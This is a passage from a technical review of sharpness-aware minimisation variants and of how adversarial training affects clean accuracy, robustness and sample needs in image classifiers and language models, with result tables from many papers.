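They describe their results as preliminary. They tested one network on one dataset without data augmentation, and the accuracies are far below the 95% or more that a ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 with standard training. They also picked the noise settings from 60 candidates by validation accuracy, then reported accuracy on the same validation images, which biases the results in favour of the noise. SAM's advantage also depends on the baseline. It is 3.8 points over SGD with the same weight decay, but 2.4 points over SGD without weight decay.

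In another recent experiment, training with random weight noise made networks more tolerant of disturbed weights but did not improve their accuracy when the weights were undisturbed. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 for use on analogue chips, whose circuits disturb the stored weights. Without any disturbance at test time, a normally trained network reached 79.3% accuracy, and networks trained with random weight noise reached between 77.1% and 79.0%. At a fairly high level of test noise, accuracy was 56.2% after normal training and 71.0% after training with slightly more noise than in the test. SAM gave the best accuracy when the disturbance was small but lost most of its advantage when the disturbance was large, which Jacobson and colleagues attribute to gradients that become too small at strongly perturbed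 weights.

### What the 2026 variants change

SAM has dozens of variants, and three from 2026 each start from a different account of what is wrong with the original.

#### Fixing the rise in loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that SAM mostly penalises the length of the gradient, whereas flatness is about curvature. SAM perturbs the weights by a fixed radius ρ, which raises the linearised loss by ρ‖g‖₂, so the rise is proportional to the length of the gradient g. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the rise at σ and uses the radius σ/‖g‖₂. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 when the gradient has length 2 and 0.2 when it has length 0.5. To keep training stable, they cap the radius and reduce σ to zero in the final epochs.

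LE-SAM still penalises the length of the gradient, but on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small gradient reduces the penalty as much as halving a large one. Like SAM, it holds the perturbation fixed during the downhill step, so its update is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖₂, with a radius ρ that varies. That is the gradient of L + σ log‖g‖₂. The stated rationale for LE-SAM is that the first-order rise is now a constant, which has no gradient, so only curvature remains. This doesn't quite match the update, because the gradient's length is still penalised.

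This may be why LE-SAM has more effect early in training. On CIFAR-100, switching from SGD to SAM at epoch 160 of 200 gave nearly the same accuracy as using SAM throughout, but switching to LE-SAM that late was clearly worse than using LE-SAM throughout. LE-SAM also ended with a lower largest eigenvalue and a lower sum of eigenvalues than SAM.

#### Looking for the maximum explicitly

SAM computes a gradient one uphill step away from the current weights, then applies it at the current weights. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) explains why this helps. SAM's gradient points more directly from the current weights towards the worst point in the neighbourhood than the original gradient does. In the two-weight example, the loss at the starting weights is 0.55. Moving a distance of 0.5 along the original gradient raises it to 1.94, and moving the same distance along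 SAM's gradient raises it to 2.17. Chen and Zhou proved that SAM's gradient always raises the loss more at large enough distances if the loss is quadratic with positive curvature and the two gradients are not parallel.

When SAM takes several uphill steps, the path can bend so far that the final gradient no longer points the right way when applied at the starting weights. On CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy was 80.93% with one step and 80.65% with four. XSAM measures the loss in 20 to 40 directions, ranging from the uphill direction, through SAM's gradient, to well past it. It then moves the weights opposite to the direction with the highest loss. The best direction changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough and training takes hardly any longer. XSAM's accuracy was 81.27% with one step and 81.37% with four.

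#### Damping the steepest direction

Duan, Chen and Guan (2026) propose *X-SAM*, a different method with almost the same name. They tracked the angle between SAM's gradient and the direction of greatest curvature in a small convolutional network. For about 45% of training, the two were within ten degrees of perpendicular, so the update could hardly reduce the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. X-SAM occasionally estimates that direction and weakens the gradient's component along it. With a ResNet-18, its average gain over four SAM-type methods was 1.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100.

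#### How large the gains are

The table gives test accuracies for the first two variants:

| Variant | Dataset and network | SGD | SAM | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LE-SAM | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.31% | 96.52% | 96.60% |
| LE-SAM | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.31% | 80.17% | 81.51% |
| LE-SAM | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.55% | 83.42% | 84.91% |
| LE-SAM | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.02% | 76.70% | 77.41% |
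| XSAM | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.55% | 80.93% | 81.24% |
| XSAM | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | 77.04% | 77.22% |

Both groups find that SAM beats SGD by about two points on CIFAR-100, which independently supports Foret and colleagues' results. The variants usually improve on SAM by less than SAM improves on SGD. Plain SAM with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 scored 0.76 points higher in Chen and Zhou's experiments than in Wang and colleagues'. That difference is larger than XSAM's whole gain, so tuning the baseline can matter as much as changing the method.

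### Do flat weights protect against changed inputs?

For any single example, a change to the input can be reproduced by a change to the network's first-layer weights. If the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, changing x by r changes the layer's output by Wr. Adding the matrix Wrxᵀ/‖x‖₂² to W has the same effect on that example, and the size of this weight change is ‖Wr‖₂/‖x‖₂. So if the loss on an example stays low for every first-layer weight change of size up to ρ, it also stays low for every input change with ‖Wr‖₂ ≤ ρ‖x‖₂. For example, if x has length 10, ρ is 0.05 and W stretches no vector more than twofold, this covers all input changes up to length 0.25.

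SAM gives a weaker guarantee than this. It lowers the average loss of a group of examples under one shared weight change, whereas an attacker can choose a different perturbation r for every input. SAM also checks only one direction per update.

Flatness around the training data can coexist with wrong answers a short distance away. Han and colleagues use a formula for the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues in the last layer, from a line of work that includes *When flatness does (not) guarantee adversarial robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026). Each example contributes

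‖φ‖₂² × the sum over classes of p(1 − p),

where φ is the input to the last layer and p is the predicted probability of a class. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. The formula does not depend on which class is correct. An attack that makes the network confidently wrong therefore takes it to another flat place, and a network can look flat merely because it is confident. Andriushchenko and colleagues make a related point about linear models: once the training error is zero, scaling up the weights drives even adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction.

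Direct measurements of robustness are limited. Wang and colleagues attacked networks trained on clean images with SAM and LE-SAM. Under a max-norm attack of radius 1/255, SAM kept 55.5% of CIFAR-10 images correct and LE-SAM 57.9%. On CIFAR-100, SAM kept 27.5% correct and LE-SAM 29.9%. LE-SAM, which found flatter weights, was thus slightly more robust, but the comparison did not include a network trained with SGD, so it cannot show how much robustness SAM itself adds. The attacks also removed a large part of the networks' clean accuracy, even though the radius was only an eighth of the usual 8/255.

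#### Perturbing both

Weight perturbations can supplement adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) perturbs both the weights and the inputs during adversarial training to improve robust accuracy on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues group this method with SAM as one that minimises sharpness. However, SAM flattens the loss on clean images, while adversarial weight perturbation flattens the loss on attacked images and so still needs an attack on every batch. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also separates the clean loss from the robust loss when it measures flatness.

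Adversarial training on inputs can also flatten the loss as a function of the weights, even though the weights aren't perturbed. In normal training with full-batch gradient descent and learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it. Gradient descent is unstable above this curvature, because on a parabola each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last. Feng and Paudice found that in adversarially trained networks the eigenvalue also rose at first, but then fell well below 2/η, across several architectures, datasets and attack methods. They computed the curvature on the attacked inputs, held fixed, so their result applies to the adversarial loss and doesn't show that the loss on clean inputs also became flatter.

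## Why does accuracy on ordinary test data fall in some settings and rise in others?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers. In one recent test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percentage points at the standard max-norm radius of 8/255. Adversarial training has raised clean accuracy, mostly by about a point or less, in large image networks that normalise clean and perturbed images separately, and in language models trained on perturbed word embeddings. The outcome depends on the radius, the normalisation and how easily the model fits its data, and the last factor explains the most results.

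### The cost at each radius

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed images at five max-norm radii. The table gives its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient attack of radius 8/255:

| Training radius | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust |
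|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 69.8% | 5.1% | 60.2% | 7.2% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 66.1% | 10.8% | 58.2% | 21.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 36.8% |

Every increase in the radius lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets, and even the smallest radius gave no gain. On CIFAR-10, a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, lost 0.7 points instead of 2.0 at radius 1/255, and 9.0 instead of 11.0 at 8/255.

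### Features that help but are easy to reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a drop in ordinary accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

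With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. When the label is +1, the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A normally trained classifier therefore relies on the weak features. But an attacker who can move every feature by 2η = 0.06 shifts that mean to −0.03, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has size 1, so this attack hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

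Tsipras and colleagues studied a data distribution in which one feature matches the label (±1) with probability p and each of the others is Gaussian with mean η times the label. They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against perturbations of radius 2η or more. A classifier with clean accuracy above p must therefore have robust accuracy below p. With p = 0.95, 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

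Accuracy on ordinary test data can fall because some attacked examples look exactly like clean examples of the other class. Suppose an example has the label +1 and a strong feature of +1, and the attacker reverses its weak features. Its features then follow the same distribution as those of a clean example whose label is −1 and whose strong feature happens to be wrong, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Examples with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the clean data, while those with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the attacked data. Each point of clean accuracy that a classifier gains on the first group therefore lowers its robust accuracy on the second by 19 points.

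In the linear formula above, a positive weight on a weak feature raises the average correct-label score in proportion to η, but the attack lowers it in proportion to ε. Once ε exceeds η, the weight does more harm than good, so adversarial training drops the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The normally trained classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust classifier did not. Normal training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

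#### How far the argument applies to real images

The theorem assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and a radius large enough to reverse the weak features. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier that used only that feature would be perfect on clean and attacked data. At the assumed radius, an attacked input would nearly always have the opposite label in the clean data, but robust accuracy is still measured against the original label. But people normally see no change of class in photographs perturbed within a radius of 8/255, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists for them.

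Tsipras and colleagues gave two answers to this objection. People are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore. And even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get much of their accuracy from brittle features, so they would lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarises a different explanation from Preetum Nakkiran, that robust training conflicts with simplicity and accuracy falls because the class of models is not complex enough. Accuracy fell less in Hou and Liu's larger network, which fits this explanation, but it still fell by 9 points, so the result doesn't rule out the other explanation.

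Normally trained networks also show some conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and finds that smaller perturbations are enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the max-norm size of these perturbations roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The paper suggests that greater sensitivity, for example to the differences between dog breeds, improves accuracy but makes small changes more effective. Because the models differ in architecture, this correlation can't show that robustness itself reduces accuracy.

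### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off adjustable. Their method, TRADES, starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Vilucchio and colleagues split the adversarial error of linear models into natural error, which is the error on clean data, and boundary error, which comes from correctly classified examples within ε of the decision boundary. Hou and Liu's normally trained ResNet-18 had a natural error of 4.9% and a boundary error of 95.1% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised the natural error to 15.9% and lowered the boundary error to 41.0%, as measured by their attack.

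Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. As in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the attack can move an input to a point with a different true label.

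The TRADES objective has a separate term for each type of error:

average of [ L(prediction at x, y) + β × max over allowed r of L(prediction at x + r, prediction at x) ].

L is the cross-entropy, and the second term uses the clean prediction as its target. For a fixed clean prediction, this term differs from the KL divergence in VAT only by a constant, so both are largest at the same perturbation. The term doesn't need the label, because an example adds to the boundary error when a perturbation changes the prediction, and the first term already penalises wrong predictions. As in VAT, this term's gradient with respect to the input is zero at the unperturbed input, so TRADES starts from a tiny random shift and then takes several projected gradient steps.

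When the weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, is near zero, this is normal training. With a very large β, the network can minimise the loss by giving every input the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested values between these extremes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they trained and attacked a ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, and for MNIST they trained a small convolutional network at a radius of 0.1.

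| Weight β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust (20 steps) | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust (40 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

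On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the published model of Mądry and colleagues. Part of this advantage seems to come from choosing a different point on the same trade-off. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs just by changing its perturbation radius.

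### Clean and robust accuracy in 2026

The most widely used test of robust accuracy is now AutoAttack, the combination of strong attacks described earlier. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used it at the standard max-norm radius of 8/255 to compare several methods, each averaged over three runs. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Dataset and network | 10-step adversarial training | TRADES | RAAT |
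|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 79.7% / 47.6% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 85.4% / 51.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 55.4% / 24.5% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.5% / 27.7% | 59.9% / 27.8% |

Wang and colleagues developed RAAT after an experiment on CIFAR-10 images that the model classified correctly but that lay within 0.8/255 of the decision boundary. Weakening the training perturbations for these images hardly changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening them for the other images sharply reduced robustness. Some of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore does not improve robustness, which agrees with the earlier evidence on excessive margins. But RAAT recovers only a small part of the loss. Its clean accuracy on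 CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 is less than a point above that of ordinary adversarial training, and about 11 points below that of Hou and Liu's normally trained network.

Much larger networks reach higher robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied 18 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. One of the strongest classifies 71.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. A normally trained WideResNet-28-10 in the same paper has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a still larger network, a WideResNet-94-16, held first place on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

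Across the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 82% to 94% and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 27% to 64%. *VanillaBench* compares each robust model with a normally trained one of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean images. The only exception is CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks of radius 0.5, where some robust models match or exceed the normally trained model's clean accuracy.

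### Separate normalisation for clean and perturbed images

The clearest gains on a large image dataset come from AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They use perturbed images as extra training data, aiming to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness.

Their argument concerns batch normalisation, a common network layer that subtracts each channel's batch mean and divides by its standard deviation. This assumes the whole batch comes from similar data. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones. In an equal mixture the mean is 1, so the layer centres neither kind. At test time, the network would then normalise clean images with statistics that don't describe them.

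AdvProp gives each normalisation layer a second, auxiliary copy and trains as follows:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, running the network with the auxiliary normalisation.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main normalisation and the loss on the perturbed batch with the auxiliary one.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. All other layers are shared.

At test time, the network uses only the main normalisation. The extra copy of the normalisation adds about 0.5% more weights to a large network, but a 5-step attack raises the number of gradient computations per update from one to about seven.

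Xie and colleagues compared this with normal training and with ordinary adversarial training on the same mixture of images, in which both kinds share their normalisation. They used a max-norm radius of 4/255, and the table gives the accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Normal training | Mixed training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
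| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the ResNets' accuracy with shared normalisation statistics but raised it with separate ones. EfficientNet-B7, the largest in a family numbered B0 to B7, gained 0.6 points even with shared statistics, so separate statistics are not always necessary. Earlier work had found that adversarial training always reduced accuracy on ImageNet, but that work used a perturbation radius of 16/255 and weaker networks.

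Xie and colleagues also evaluated AdvProp-trained networks on clean images with the auxiliary normalisation. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in B0 and by 1.9 in B7, which suggests that larger networks represent clean and perturbed images more similarly. The best perturbation radius also grew with network size. When the radius increased from 1/255 to 4/255, B0's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.1%, while B7's rose from 85.0% to 85.2%. B7 reached 85.3% at 6/255. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points over normal training, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. The even larger B8 improved from 84.8% to 85.5%.

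They chose the best radius for each network on the same images that they used to report accuracy. This favours AdvProp slightly, but B7 trained with AdvProp beat normally trained B7 by at least half a point at every radius they tried. AdvProp also improved accuracy when combined with AutoAugment, the learned image distortions described earlier. With neither, B7 reached 84.0%. AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points, AdvProp alone 0.9 and both together 1.2.

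#### Corrupted and unusual images

AdvProp's gains were larger on three harder test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and its score measures error, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture but keeps the overall shapes.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C error score | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
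|---|---|---|---|
| B0, normal | 70.7 | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| B0, AdvProp | 66.2 | 7.1% | 14.6% |
| B3, normal | 62.9 | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| B3, AdvProp | 57.8 | 18.0% | 21.4% |
| B7, normal | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| B7, mixed training, shared normalisation | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| B7, AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

Separate normalisation improved B7's accuracy over the shared version by only 0.1 points on ordinary images, but by 1.5 to 4.3 points on these three test sets. The two kinds of training therefore differ more than their accuracy on ordinary images suggests. AdvProp beat normal training on all three sets for all eight EfficientNets, though B3 gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A.

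### Language models

In language models, adversarial training has often improved accuracy on ordinary text. Replacing a word is a large change that can alter a text's meaning and therefore its correct label, so most methods perturb the word embeddings instead. A slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't match any real word, but the shift can follow the gradient exactly and is likely to leave the label correct.

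#### FreeLB

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reduced the computation needed for the search. When backpropagation computes the gradient for the embeddings, it can also produce the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB takes several uphill steps on the perturbation, averages the weight gradients from all of them, and updates the weights once. Each update therefore uses several perturbed copies of every sentence, at increasing distances from the original. Dropout has to switch off the same units at every step, because otherwise each step would optimise the perturbation against a different network.

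Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model. RoBERTa-large gained most on two tasks with small training sets. Its median accuracy over five runs rose from 85.6% to 88.1% on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Its score on judging grammatical acceptability, with 8,500 training examples, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On the largest task, with 393,000 examples, it gained about 0.4 points.

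#### SMART and ALUM

SMART, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds the penalty from virtual adversarial training (VAT) to the ordinary loss and applies the perturbation to the embeddings. It also discourages updates that move the model too far from its previous state.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) kept the label-free penalty but dropped the second part, which they considered too slow to train with. Their method, ALUM, also applies the penalty during pre-training, when the model learns to fill in missing words. They argue that a label-free penalty suits this task because several words may fit a gap, so the original word is an unreliable label. A penalty weight of 10 worked better for pre-training, and they used a weight of 1 for fine-tuning.

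They pre-trained BERT for a million steps and switched on the penalty for the second half. As a control, they trained a standard model for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long:

| Pre-training | Questions about a text (SQuAD 1.1) | With unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) | Sentence inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
| Standard, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
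| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

The first two columns are F1 scores. Longer standard training added 0.5 to 1.3 points to the scores in the first row, and ALUM added another 0.8 to 2.4. When Liu and colleagues continued pre-training RoBERTa, standard training brought no further gain, but ALUM did.

#### Perturbing embeddings or replacing words

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. They fine-tuned a small BERT model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using either the IMDB or the shorter Movie Reviews (MR) dataset. They then tested it on the same dataset and on Yelp business reviews. The last two columns give the average success rate of four attacks that replace words, where lower is better:

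| Training | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy after IMDB | MR accuracy | Yelp accuracy after MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Augmentation by back-translation | 93.4% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Word replacement (A2T) | 92.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| Word replacement (BERT-Attack) | 92.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
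| Embeddings, label-free penalty | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| Embeddings, loss on the true label | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |

Perturbing embeddings to raise the loss on the true label improved accuracy in all four columns, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Replacing words lowered accuracy everywhere but made attacks less successful. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to replacements that change a review's meaning but not its label. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, improved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. They think this is because back-translation takes the whole context into account.

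An attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than an attack on text only if its radius is large enough to reach the replacement words. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack strictly stronger because it can make changes that no text can. Altinisik and colleagues used an L2 limit of 0.003. Their models trained on embedding perturbations had little robustness to word replacement, and on IMDB they were less robust than models given standard training.

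They also looked for neurons associated with particular parts of speech. After embedding training, neurons matched six of the eight categories they list more closely, but matched past-tense verbs and adverbs less closely. This is weak support for their explanation that more specialised neurons improve accuracy. Their accuracy results also come from only one small model and one type of task, and the differences on IMDB are small.

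#### More recent language models

A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still cites FreeLB as a method that improves generalisation in most scenarios. But recent work often uses embedding perturbations to stop chat models from complying with harmful requests. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the perturbed examples on which the model does worst. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* finds, for a simplified model, that protection against changes to the text also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small. These papers aim at robustness, so the gains in ordinary accuracy from 2019 to 2022 may not carry over to current models.

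### Weighing the explanations

The perturbation radius largely determines how far accuracy falls, as Hou and Liu's results show, but not whether it falls. At a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points with shared normalisation and gained 0.4 with separate normalisation. Mixing clean images into the training batches isn't enough to prevent a drop, since Tsipras and colleagues still found one.

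If a perturbation changes an input's correct label but training keeps the old one, the model learns a wrong answer. This is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy after word replacement, and the theoretical examples of Tsipras and Zhang depend on it. It does not explain well the lower accuracy on photographs when training uses perturbations of up to 8/255, because people still classify the perturbed photographs correctly.

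Normalisation is the explanation with the best-controlled evidence, because AdvProp's ResNet results came from two versions with the same network, images and radius. It may also help explain the difference between images and text, since BERT and similar models normalise each word's representation separately, so perturbed examples can't distort the statistics of clean ones.

Hou and Liu's method trains one network that receives the perturbation radius as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift each channel. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.9% clean accuracy with the radius set to 0 and 45.2% robust accuracy with it set to 8/255. Most of the weights can therefore serve both clean and robust accuracy. But the user must know the strength of the attack in advance, and clean accuracy was still 1.2 points lower than with normal training.

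Liu and colleagues suggest that pre-training on unlabelled text may reconcile accuracy with robustness, and that shifted embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than shifted pixels do. They tested neither idea. Pre-training can't be essential, because AdvProp improved accuracy in networks trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues cite gains from adversarial training in simpler text classifiers and translation models.

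One factor is how easily the model fits its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued, for linear models, that a model that struggles to fit its training set has little to gain from a harder task. Results from AdvProp and FreeLB are consistent with this. With AdvProp, larger networks gained more and tolerated larger perturbation radii, and FreeLB helped large pre-trained models most on small tasks. Robust CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, show signs of underfitting. According to Salvatore and colleagues, they typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the right class on images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for normal networks.

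A larger network doesn't always gain accuracy. A ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation, while the EfficientNet-B7 gained, and Xie and colleagues could not say which part of the architecture caused the difference.

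## Does it help or hurt when training data are scarce?

Adversarial training can help or hurt, and either effect tends to be larger when the training set is small. Adversarial training and gradient penalties have raised accuracy by up to a few percentage points on small sets of digits and photographs. Adversarial training has lowered accuracy where resisting the perturbations takes a more complicated function than the training examples can determine. If the attack targets the feature that identifies the class, training against that attack on a few dozen examples can reduce even robust accuracy.

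Adversarial training could plausibly help or hurt when data are scarce. A regulariser adds information to the training data, which should help most when there are few examples. But a robust classifier has to be right throughout a region around each input, and this can take more examples to learn than being right at the input itself.

### How many examples robust prediction needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured the difference in a simple two-class model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is y times a fixed vector μ, plus independent Gaussian noise in each of its d entries. The vector μ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, can be as large as a small constant times the fourth root of d.

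One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if the classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weight vector. Under max-norm attacks with a fixed radius ε of up to 1/4, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50% or more.

An attack of radius ε lowers a linear model's correct-label score by ε‖w‖₁. Noise in the weights increases this sum but largely cancels out of the clean score, so robust accuracy can require more data than clean accuracy. With d = 10,000, every entry of μ equal to +1 or −1, and σ = 5, weights taken from one example give a clean error below 0.1%, but an attack of radius 0.25 makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and brings the robust error below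 0.1% too.

The lower bound holds for any learning method because a few examples give the learner only a rough estimate of μ, which the attacker can exploit. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value, the attack stays within its limit and the learner can no longer tell the classes apart.

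The gap depends on the data. In a second model, every input entry is +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of these values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers can't round, and the number of examples they need still grows roughly as √d. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

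In experiments on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks needed many more training images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. Normal training usually gave the best clean accuracy on all three datasets, which is evidence against a general benefit from adversarial training on small samples.

#### A guarantee for the hardest data

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict this gap. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. If some classifier in the chosen family has no robust error, the number of examples needed is proportional to the family's VC dimension (a standard measure of its flexibility) divided by the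 target error.

The guarantee requires training many robust models on random subsets of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Idealised adversarial training, which fits a single model by minimising the robust training error, can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Montasser also proved that the number of models sometimes has to grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

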